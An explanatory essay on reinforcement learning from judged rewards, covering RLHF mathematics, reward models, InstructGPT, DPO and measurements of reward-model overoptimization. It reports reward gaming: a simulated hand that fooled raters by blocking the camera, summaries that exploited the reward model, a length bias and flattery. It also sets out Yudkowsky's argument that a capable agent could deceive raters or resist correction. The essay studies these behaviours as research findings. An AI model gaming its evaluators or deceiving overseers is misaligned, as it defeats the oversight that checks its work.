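# How far reinforcement learning on judged rewards has gone

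## The claim that reinforcement learning needs a simple sensed reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a number called a reward for each attempt, and changes so that attempts with high rewards become more frequent. In the work that made the method famous, the reward was easy to obtain because an Atari game keeps its own score and a game of Go ends with a winner.

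Most of what people want from a machine cannot be measured with an instrument. Someone has to judge whether a summary is faithful and clear, or whether a joke is funny. An old claim, which has circulated in several versions among researchers and on internet forums, holds that reinforcement learning cannot run on such judgments and needs a simple signal that a sensor can detect. From 2017 on, developers used judgments to train simulated robots, chatbots, image generators and mathematical provers, at first judgments by people and later those by other AI models. There is now a good deal of evidence for testing the claim, but the claim first needs to be stated precisely.

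### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs. For a game player, the input is the screen and the output is a joystick move. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is an answer. The model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a weighted list of options. The same prompt therefore yields different answers on different tries, and training depends on that variety.

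In each round of training, the policy takes a prompt and produces some answers, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward. An optimiser then adjusts the numbers inside the network so that the tokens of high-scoring answers become slightly more probable and those of low-scoring answers slightly less. The process repeats with the next batch of prompts. Nobody has to show the policy an example of a good answer, which is the main difference from training by imitation.

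In symbols, let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) the reward for that answer. To raise the average reward, the optimiser moves the policy along

E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the change to the network that would make answer y more likely, and E is an average over sampled answers. The reward r only multiplies this change. The algorithm never differentiates r, so the update depends on the reward's value but not on how it was produced, whether by a stopwatch or a panel of critics. The update therefore does not require a reward that is simple or sensed. If judged rewards fail, it is because they are too noisy, too biased, too expensive or too easy to exploit.

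Developers of language models usually add a second term. They start from a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and they do not want the hunt for reward to wreck its command of language, so they charge the policy for drifting:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. A larger coefficient β penalises this divergence more heavily.

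This objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ). Suppose the starting model gives a dull answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and the judge scores them 0 and 1. The best policy gives the good answer 23% of the time with β at 1, 86% with β at 0.25, and practically always with β at 0.1. These percentages would be the same if the rare answer were bad and the judge scored it 1 by mistake. A high β therefore limits the harm from a mistaken judge and the benefit from a sound one to the same degree.

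One more piece of machinery turns up in much recent work. A raw reward makes a poor multiplier, because on an easy prompt every answer may score 0.9 and the optimiser would then reinforce all of them. It needs a baseline. Older methods trained a second network to predict the reward that a prompt would normally bring. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the second network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each with its siblings:

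advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two answers out of eight pass a test, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

With judged rewards, subtracting the mean helps because it removes the effect of a judge that scores every answer harshly. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. A judge that gives seven answers 7.0 and the eighth 7.1 pushes the policy towards the eighth exactly as hard as a judge that gives seven zeros and a ten. A slight but consistent bias towards longer answers, for example, can therefore steer training whenever the scores in a group don't otherwise differ.

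### Measured and judged rewards

A measured reward comes from a fixed procedure, such as a game score, a unit test (a short program that checks whether other code behaves as it should), a match with an answer key, or a formal proof checker. A judged reward comes from an evaluator, human or AI, who must interpret the output to score it. People cannot score millions of outputs, so developers often train a reward model on human comparisons to predict which output a person would prefer, or prompt a language model to act as a judge. Both kinds of reward count as judged. A reward model's score is a prediction of a person's opinion, and it is unreliable for some outputs, even though the model is a fixed procedure in the sense that it always gives the same answer the same score.

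A reward is judged, rather than measured, if a person or model has to interpret the output while training runs. Some cases are close to the border. An AI judge that has an answer key and only decides whether "one half" matches "0.5" still interprets, so it can err, but the reward is close to a measured one because the key determines nearly all of the result. If the same judge decides whether an essay meets a list of criteria, the reward is judged. A thumbs-up button also gives a judged reward, because each click records a person's opinion, even though a program counts the clicks. Measured rewards depend on human judgement too, since people write the unit tests and choose which theorem the proof checker checks, but nobody has to interpret the output during training.

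A measured reward can also be complex. A formal proof checker gives a measured reward using elaborate logic, while a click is a very simple signal.

### Versions of the claim

The bluntest version of the claim is in *All of pinyaka's Comments + Replies*, one user's collected comments on LessWrong, a rationality and AI forum. In a debate about human motivation, probably from early 2015 judging by the surrounding comments, pinyaka suggested to another user, Houshalter, that the brain has a reward system that fires on a few sensory cues, such as receiving social deference. Houshalter answered that no sense organ detects deference, so the brain has to infer it from a model of the world, itself inferred from sensory data. In Houshalter's view, reinforcement learning works with a simple reward signal and is no use for social instincts, morality or "anything you can't just build a simple sensor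 to detect". pinyaka replied, "Why can't the result of inference work for reinforcement learning?"

pinyaka later marked that reply as no longer endorsed. The question is a good one all the same, because a reward model is the result of an inference: from past comparisons, a network infers what a rater would say about something new. Houshalter had no objection to inference as such, either. The design Houshalter preferred was an agent that carries a model of the universe and computes its utility from that model, for instance by counting the paperclips in it. What Houshalter doubted was that an external reward signal could carry anything so complicated.

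A dispute about superintelligence had covered some of the same ground nine years earlier. In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Hibbard (2006) replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who had attacked Hibbard's 2001 proposal to give a superintelligent machine human happiness as its reward. The machine would have hard-wired recognition of happy faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might make tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. By 2004 Hibbard had dropped the hard-wiring. In his newer scheme, the machine learns what happiness is, with human agreement as the reward, and then uses happiness, as it has learned to recognise it, as the reward for its behaviour. Laboratories later built systems with much the same two layers.

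Yudkowsky thought the change made no difference, and his reason is still central to the worry about learned rewards. Any capable system can tell a smiley from a smiling human, but it may still put both in the same category. Suppose its training examples label some human smiles "plus" and some dogs, cats, boats and cars "minus". A rule that admits only human smiles fits those examples as well as one that also admits smileys. The system can't tell from the examples which rule the trainer had in mind, and Yudkowsky added that extra computing power would not help. His parallel example for the two-layer scheme was tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

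Hibbard replied that people manage to agree on what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He also asked Yudkowsky whether reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence, or could succeed at intelligence and then fail at friendliness. Yudkowsky answered that he believed reinforcement learning was "not, in fact, adequate to intelligence", but that friendliness was the failure under discussion. He cited a US Army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to detect cloudy days instead. Hibbard cited the researcher Eric Baum's experiments on credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions earned a reward. Neither example settled the matter, but Hibbard's question was a good one, because much of the later argument about judged rewards shifts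 between the claim that they won't work and the claim that they will work and go wrong.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, took nearly the opposite position to Houshalter's. His reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal has to be a single number that the agent receives, but the hypothesis does not specify where the number comes from or how much interpretation went into it. At the 2023 event that Taha describes, Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas discussed morality in these terms, with other people's approval as one of the rewards for behaving well.

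In his essay *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, from about 2016, Richard Loosemore granted that reinforcement learning works where the reward is clear and the possible behaviours are short and few. But he thought it was hopeless as the overall controller of an intelligent mind, because at that level reward signals are "virtually impossible to find" and the behaviours are too long and too many. He argued that someone who endures years of poverty at college and then gets a good job has not learned to do so by repeating the experiment, and that a student who applies a rule of calculus has not first tried jumping on the table and singing. He claimed that learning to cook a meal by reinforcement would take all the computing power in the local galactic cluster.

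A commenter pointed out that a reinforcement learner may predict future reward by any method, and that AlphaGo, the Go program, discards most moves without searching them. Pretraining has since answered the objection about the singing student. A language model trained on a large amount of mathematics proposes plausible steps from the start, so reinforcement learning only has to choose among them. Loosemore's forecast about computing power now looks wrong, but his remark about missing reward signals has held up better, since the games in which reinforcement learning had its early successes all had a clear score.

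Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI with far more sympathy for the method, made the same remark in August 2024 about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on a reward model. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he called the reward model "just a vibe check", a proxy for what looks good to raters and no substitute for solving the problem. He said training cannot go on for long before the policy finds responses that game the reward model. In his view, nobody had yet convincingly shown actual reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale, because nobody knew how to give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. Within months, models trained on checkable answers met this challenge for mathematics and code, but not for summaries or jokes.

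Karpathy's complaint was about how far RLHF can be pushed. He plainly did not mean that it does nothing, since it had by then shaped most of the chatbots in use.

### Grounded rewards and the ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton made the most careful case against judged rewards. (David Silver led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind.) They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a proposed action before seeing its results. They argue that training on such ratings usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. For example, they say, an agent trained 5,000 years ago to match human experts' answers might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past each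 of these stages by testing their ideas against the world.

As a remedy, Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which arise from the consequences of an action, such as exam results for a language tutor, resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, or the measured strength of a new material. A grounded reward can still be a judgment rather than a measurement. If a user eats a cake and reports that it was tasty, that report is an opinion, but it counts as grounded because the user tried the result. Silver and Sutton object to judging the recipe without tasting the cake.

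Silver and Sutton, two of the strongest advocates of rewards based on measured consequences, also give human judgement a role. No single signal such as heart rate can express everything a user wants, so they sketch a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reported satisfaction then adjusts the network over time, so the learned reward depends on human approval. They describe this as two-level optimisation, with user feedback as the upper-level goal and grounded signals at the lower level, and they hope a small amount of human data will achieve a lot.

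Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, have objected that the upper level cannot fix the lower one's problems. The network might choose weights for a hundred signals, but if a very capable agent would do something dreadful in pursuit of any one of them or any mixture, a clever method of choosing the mixture does not help. A powerful enough agent whose goal is based on heart rate and step counts has reason to force the user to exercise and to stop anyone from changing its instructions. An unhappy user can correct the agent only while it cannot prevent this. The objection concerns agents far more capable than a fitness app, and it does not affect the ceiling argument.

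The ceiling argument has a different weakness, which is that judging is often easier than doing. A diner who cannot cook can tell which of two soups is better, and a cook who learns from such verdicts may become a far better cook than the diner. Pooled verdicts can also be more accurate than any one judge's if the judges' errors are independent. Silver and Sutton can fairly say that training stalls where the evaluators stop recognising improvement. How far that point lies above the evaluators' own skill is an empirical question, and the answer presumably differs between cooking and quantum physics.

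### No signal is ground truth

Yudkowsky later listed reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. One of its arguments counts against both sensed and judged rewards. When humans generate the reward, an agent can earn it by doing what they want, or by deceiving them, corrupting them or replacing them with something that presses the reward button. The reward is the same in each case, so it doesn't reliably show whether the action was good.

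The argument also applies to the environment. Yudkowsky writes that no function of a webcam's picture guarantees that people outside the frame are safe whenever the webcam shows the right things. A reward based on a sensor specifies what the reading should be, but the operators care about the conditions the sensor is meant to measure. On this argument, measured rewards have no special advantage over judged ones, since an agent that could flatter a panel of critics could also warm a thermometer with a match.

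MIRI's list includes one additional objection to judged rewards. Human raters make systematic errors, and a system that learns their ratings faithfully learns the errors too. More data will not average these errors out. These objections all concern highly capable agents that optimise the signal hard, so they give no reason to doubt that a few thousand human ratings can improve a summary.

In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, rejects the premise. He argues that reward "chisels cognition", meaning that it shapes how the system thinks, and that nobody needs a signal that would be safe to maximise. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs can start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, and the treat works even though lifting the paws isn't the goal. Turner expects the main difficulty to be that training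 signals might instil undesired values in the system. He disputes that a trained system must come to want the reward itself.

If Turner is right, a fallible judge can still train a system well, as long as its mistakes don't reward bad habits too often. But if a trained system does come to pursue the judge's score itself, it could exploit any mistake the judge makes.

### Three readings

People who say that reinforcement learning needs a simple sensed reward may mean any of three things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

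1. Judged rewards cannot train anything. Houshalter's comment, taken at its word, comes to this for everything without a simple sensor. A single clear counterexample would refute it: a system that acquires a skill from judged rewards when nobody has written a measure of that skill. The comparison has to be with the same system before training, since a pretrained model may have had the skill all along. It also helps to know whether plain imitation of good examples would have done as well.

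2. Judged rewards cannot take a system past its evaluator. This is the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe. A test needs some independent way to tell that the policy has become better than its judge, and on tasks that call for judged rewards such a yardstick is usually missing. The most telling experiments will be ones where an answer key exists and the experimenters keep it out of training. They should also report how well the evaluator does the task itself, because a policy that writes better than its judge writes has not thereby outrun what the judge can recognise.

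3. Judged rewards fail when a policy optimises them hard. Karpathy said so of chatbots, and Yudkowsky's list says so of far more powerful agents. Here one wants two numbers over the whole course of training: the training score, which the policy is learning to raise, and a reference score from some more trusted source that plays no part in training. If the first keeps climbing while the second levels off or drops, the reward has stopped tracking quality, and the useful facts are how soon that happens and whether a better judge, a fresh one or a higher KL penalty postpones it. Measured rewards need the same test, since policies game unit tests as well. A failure that both kinds share is no argument for sensors.

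## Learning from human comparisons: a simulated backflip, summaries and InstructGPT

About six years before Houshalter doubted that a reward signal could convey a judgment, Knox and Stone (2009) described a way to train a Tetris program with human feedback in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They called the method TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watched the program play and pressed one key to approve of a move and another to disapprove. The program learned from these key presses to predict how the trainer would rate any possible move, then chose the move with the highest predicted rating. It did not add up future rewards, as reinforcement learning normally does, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered where a move would lead.

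Nine people trained Tetris agents this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. Programs that learned from the game's own score had made little or no progress by that point, but the best of them later reached hundreds of thousands of lines, after 3,000 games or more. Most of the trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. That looks like the ceiling Silver and Sutton describe, although TAMER's predictor was a simple weighted sum of features of the board and may have limited the agents as much as the trainers did. The trainers also knew that the aim was a high game score, so a measure of the skill already existed, and this makes TAMER an imperfect test of the idea that judged rewards cannot train anything.

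### How a reward model learns from comparisons

TAMER needs an attentive person for as long as the agent is learning. A neural network that learns a video game by trial and error may need thousands of hours of play, far more than anyone can rate, so researchers train a reward model to rate the play instead. The usual method has three steps.

1. Collect pairs. A person sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. Researchers ask for comparisons because people tend to be more consistent when they compare than when they give absolute scores.
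2. Fit the reward model. The network gives each output a score r, and the optimiser adjusts the network until the scores predict the choices.
3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning, with r as the reward.

For the second step, researchers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into the probability that a person will prefer output A to output B:

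P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( r(A) − r(B) ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' Elo points gives each player's chance of winning. The reward model's training minimises the loss

loss = −log sigmoid( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

which is small when the scores predicted the person's choice and large when they didn't.

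Suppose the model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts with 73% probability that a labeller will pick A. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller picks A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller picks B. The optimiser then raises the score of the chosen summary and lowers the other, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.27 if the labeller picks A and 0.73 if the labeller picks B. If 73 out of 100 labellers choose A, these adjustments cancel out and the difference stays at 1.

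Adding 10 to every score would change none of these predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. The gap between two scores reflects how reliably people agree on which output is better, not by how much. A trivial flaw that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious error that half the labellers miss.

### The backflip and the robot hand

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this method to simulated robots and Atari games. Their agents started from random behaviour and never saw the true reward. The researchers also hid the signal that a robot had fallen over or a game had ended, because an agent could have learned from it that something had gone wrong. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and then compared video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds over a typical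 pair. The policy and the reward model trained at the same time, so the contractors kept receiving new clips as the agent improved. The researchers also built in an assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, since contractors make mistakes even on obvious pairs.

The researchers used the true reward only as a reference score, to compare their agents with others trained on it directly. On eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons came close to the others on every task. With 1,400 comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward in place of a person, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward guided the agents better because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

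Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games, each of which used 5,500 human comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random has little to learn from because it seldom overtakes a car. The labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat one trained on the game's score by the same kind of algorithm. In Qbert, the agent with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The agent with human feedback also did badly at Breakout. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback*, that the system failed outright on Qbert and Breakout, whereas the paper reports that agents with program-generated comparisons improved a good deal at Breakout without matching ordinary training. All the results with real human feedback come from single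 runs, so small differences between games mean little.

The backflip tests the first reading better, because the simulated one-legged robot had no built-in reward for backflips. The researchers themselves compared about 900 pairs of clips, which took less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience during training. Pretraining can't explain the result, because the policy didn't start from a pretrained model. Imitation wasn't an obvious alternative either, because a person can hardly demonstrate a backflip in a one-legged body.

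A sensed reward for backflips is also possible. OpenAI's researchers wrote one in two hours, a short formula that combines backward rotation, height and a few speeds, and it worked. But the agent trained on comparisons never received that formula and took less human time, and the researchers, who were also its trainers, thought it flipped more elegantly. So the strongest version of the claim, that judged rewards cannot train anything, was already false in June 2017.

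The same project produced two failures with different causes. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The human evaluators could not judge depth from the video and approved. OpenAI dealt with this by drawing thick white lines in the scene as depth cues. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. This happened when the researchers collected all the comparisons early in training, so the reward model had to extrapolate to situations no labeller had rated. Fresh comparisons during training corrected the Pong problem, but they would not have corrected the robot's behaviour, because the labellers would have kept approving of it.

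### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

In 2019 an OpenAI team used human comparisons to train a language model to write summaries, but the model mostly copied sentences from the source. The labellers liked this, although the researchers did not. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore put much of their effort into the labellers. They trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who did poorly. By the end, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of test pairs, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. A majority vote of three labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller.

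The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The team started with pretrained models similar to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, and trained them to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then collected 64,832 comparisons, fitted reward models to them and ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the summaries of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the Reddit users' own in 61% of pairs. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate, the figure was 43%.

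Part of the advantage came from length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries and labellers liked the extra coverage. After a statistical correction for length, labellers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to the users' own about 65% of the time, about five points less than without the correction. The reward model favoured length more than the people whose judgments it was trained to imitate. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the shorter version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about 76% of the time. The larger reward model could also detect errors in content. When the roles of the people in a summary were swapped, it scored the correct version higher 97% of the time.

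Stiennon and colleagues also deliberately overtrained policies against an earlier reward model, lowering the KL penalty step by step, and asked people to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Quality rose at first and then fell, until people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower. An overtrained policy turned a Reddit user's plain sentence about wanting to learn gymnastics into "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by question marks, swearing and a plea for help. Its summaries of different posts (about an unrepaired fridge, a roommate's rent and a talkative ex) followed much the same template. The policy had learned to write a kind of text that no labeller had rated and that the reward model happened to score highly. Later researchers measured this rise and fall in detail.

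A measured reward did worse than the learned reward models on the same task. ROUGE is a standard formula that scores a summary by its overlap with a reference text. The team drew many summaries from the imitation model and kept the one ROUGE scored highest, then did the same with the reward models. As they drew more candidates, the quality of the summaries selected with ROUGE peaked sooner and at a much lower level than the quality of those selected with the reward models. Developers who preferred measured rewards would therefore have ended up with worse summaries.

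### InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, not to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the summarisation method to almost anything OpenAI's customers typed, from brainstorming to fiction, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A single ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no further human labels.

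Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The labellers whose comparisons trained the reward model agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. A second group, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the first group's quirks.

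InstructGPT picked up some habits that labellers had rewarded. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

Training also lowered the model's performance on standard tests, as these scores for the 175-billion-parameter models show. The models saw no worked examples in these tests, and a higher score is better on all of them.

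| Test | GPT-3 | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, common-sense completion (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

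The judged reward caused only some of these losses. On DROP, most of the loss came from the imitation stage, before any reward model was involved. The drop in translation came mainly from reinforcement learning. In tests on the smallest model, raising the KL penalty to 100 times its normal value did not reverse the losses. Continuing to train the model on ordinary text from its pretraining during reinforcement learning helped more, and the released InstructGPT models used that mixture.

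### What the pretrained model contributed

InstructGPT is weaker evidence than the backflip that judged rewards can create a skill, because GPT-3 could already do much of what the labellers wanted. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Adding the best one to every prompt raised the share of comparisons in which labellers preferred GPT-3's output to InstructGPT's from 15% to 29%. A good prompt therefore recovered some of the gain without further training.

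Imitation recovered more, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to the 175-billion-parameter model that had learned only from the contractors' written answers. This is the fairest test in the paper, and it shows a substantial gain from comparisons and reinforcement learning. It isn't quite fair, though, because InstructGPT learned from the rankings as well as the written answers. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair test of their own method would have spent the same amount of labellers' time on writing high-quality summaries for the imitation model to learn from. They considered that too expensive, so their results don't show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time.

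In another experiment, they compared reinforcement learning with drawing many summaries from the imitation model and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score. When the two methods reached the same average reward, people rated their summaries about equally good. Reinforcement learning therefore worked largely by making the model write more often a kind of summary it already wrote occasionally. This is expected from the exact solution given earlier for training with a KL penalty. That solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero.

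The small model's win over the large one fits the same account. Labellers preferred the small InstructGPT's answers to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though it got 55% right on HellaSwag and GPT-3 got 78%. Reinforcement learning had made the small model more useful to people who type instructions without giving it the larger model's abilities. The difference in computation also supports this account. Ouyang and colleagues put the final training of their largest model at 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

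The RLHF Book, an online textbook, calls this the elicitation view, in which later training draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. It compares this to the work of a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a given chassis and spends the year improving everything around it. The book rejects the stronger theory that such training only teaches style, since reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has raised models' scores on a range of reasoning tests. But those problems had checkable answers, and when rewards are based on human preferences instead, the book predicts mostly changes in style and a smaller gain in capability.

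### Human preference data in 2025 and 2026

When ChatGPT became famous in early 2023, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was nearly all the training developers did after pretraining. By 2026 it was one of several stages. The RLHF Book describes a typical sequence of imitating good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Preference data mainly shapes qualities that are hard to write down, such as warmth, tone and layout, and also helps make models both helpful and harmless.

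Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *InstructionCP*, a 2024 paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists several such methods, of which the first is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues in 2023. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes it as training the policy through a loss built on the Bradley-Terry model. The trick is to run the exact solution backwards. If a policy is the best possible one for some reward r, then r must equal β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it disappears when one subtracts their scores. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and its frozen starting copy:

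loss = −log sigmoid( β · log[ π(A)/π_ref(A) ] − β · log[ π(B)/π_ref(B) ] )

where A is the answer the labeller preferred. The policy has in effect become its own reward model, and training looks like ordinary supervised learning on pairs. The price is that basic DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Nobody rates what the changed policy now writes, which is the condition under which the Pong agent went wrong. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, also on *InstructionCP*'s list, does without pairs altogether and needs only a label that says whether a single answer is desirable.

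Developers now also use comparisons made by AI judges and approval from users, who may reward flattery. Where developers still train a reward model, the RLHF Book says there is no firmly established best practice for doing so. The difficulties it describes still include the bias towards long answers that Stiennon and colleagues measured in 2020.

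## Measuring how far a learned reward can be pushed before quality falls

As Stiennon and colleagues trained policies harder against one reward model, people's opinion of the summaries improved and then got worse. Researchers call training past that peak overoptimization. Developers would like to know in advance where the peak lies, but plotting the curve is expensive because each point needs its own batch of human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a model.

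### A large reward model as the human

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treats the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. A policy wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT's prompts, and the large model labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers set aside 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for checking and used the rest to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, with the standard Bradley-Terry method. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a small model's score (the training score) and used the large model's score as the reference score. Reference scores are scaled so that the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

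They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling keeps whichever of n answers has the highest training score and leaves the network unchanged. A larger n means stronger optimisation. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

### Two curves and their peaks

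Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the reference score R:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·ln d)

The coefficient a describes how fast quality improves with distance, and b describes how fast that improvement wears off. Both coefficients differ between the two methods.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a score of a²/(4b). The score returns to zero at d = a/b, twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a score of b times that distance. The score returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is always about 2.72 times the peak distance.

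In an invented case of reinforcement learning with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the reference score peaks at 0.74 when d = e² = 7.39, a KL divergence of about 55. At d = 12 the score is still 0.62, so a small overshoot does little harm. At d = 20.1 it is zero, and the policy is no better than it was before training. The training score keeps rising roughly in line with d, so a developer who tracked only that score would not see the decline.

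The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement, because each step starts from the policy produced by the previous one, while best-of-n sampling only searches near the starting policy. When Gao and colleagues instead plotted the reference score against the training score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak reference score.

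### What moved the peak

Larger reward models moved the peak to a larger d and a higher score. For reinforcement learning, a hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Because the peak formula contains an exponential, a small change in b has a large effect. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.1 to 0.08 moves the peak from d = 7.4 to 15.6 and raises the score there from 0.74 to 1.25.

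More comparisons also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, barely below the 0.693 from guessing, while a single pass over 8,000 different ones gave 0.655.

The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher reference score and gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but its score peaked at nearly the same distance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this finding rests on two policy sizes. It also cites a result for methods like DPO in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion one. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the same curve appears there too. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment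 Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) fits Gao and colleagues' formula to policies trained this way on Reddit summaries.

The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, but at any given distance it raised only the training score, not the reference score. In effect, the penalty stopped training early, which helps if training would otherwise have run past the peak and hurts if not. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

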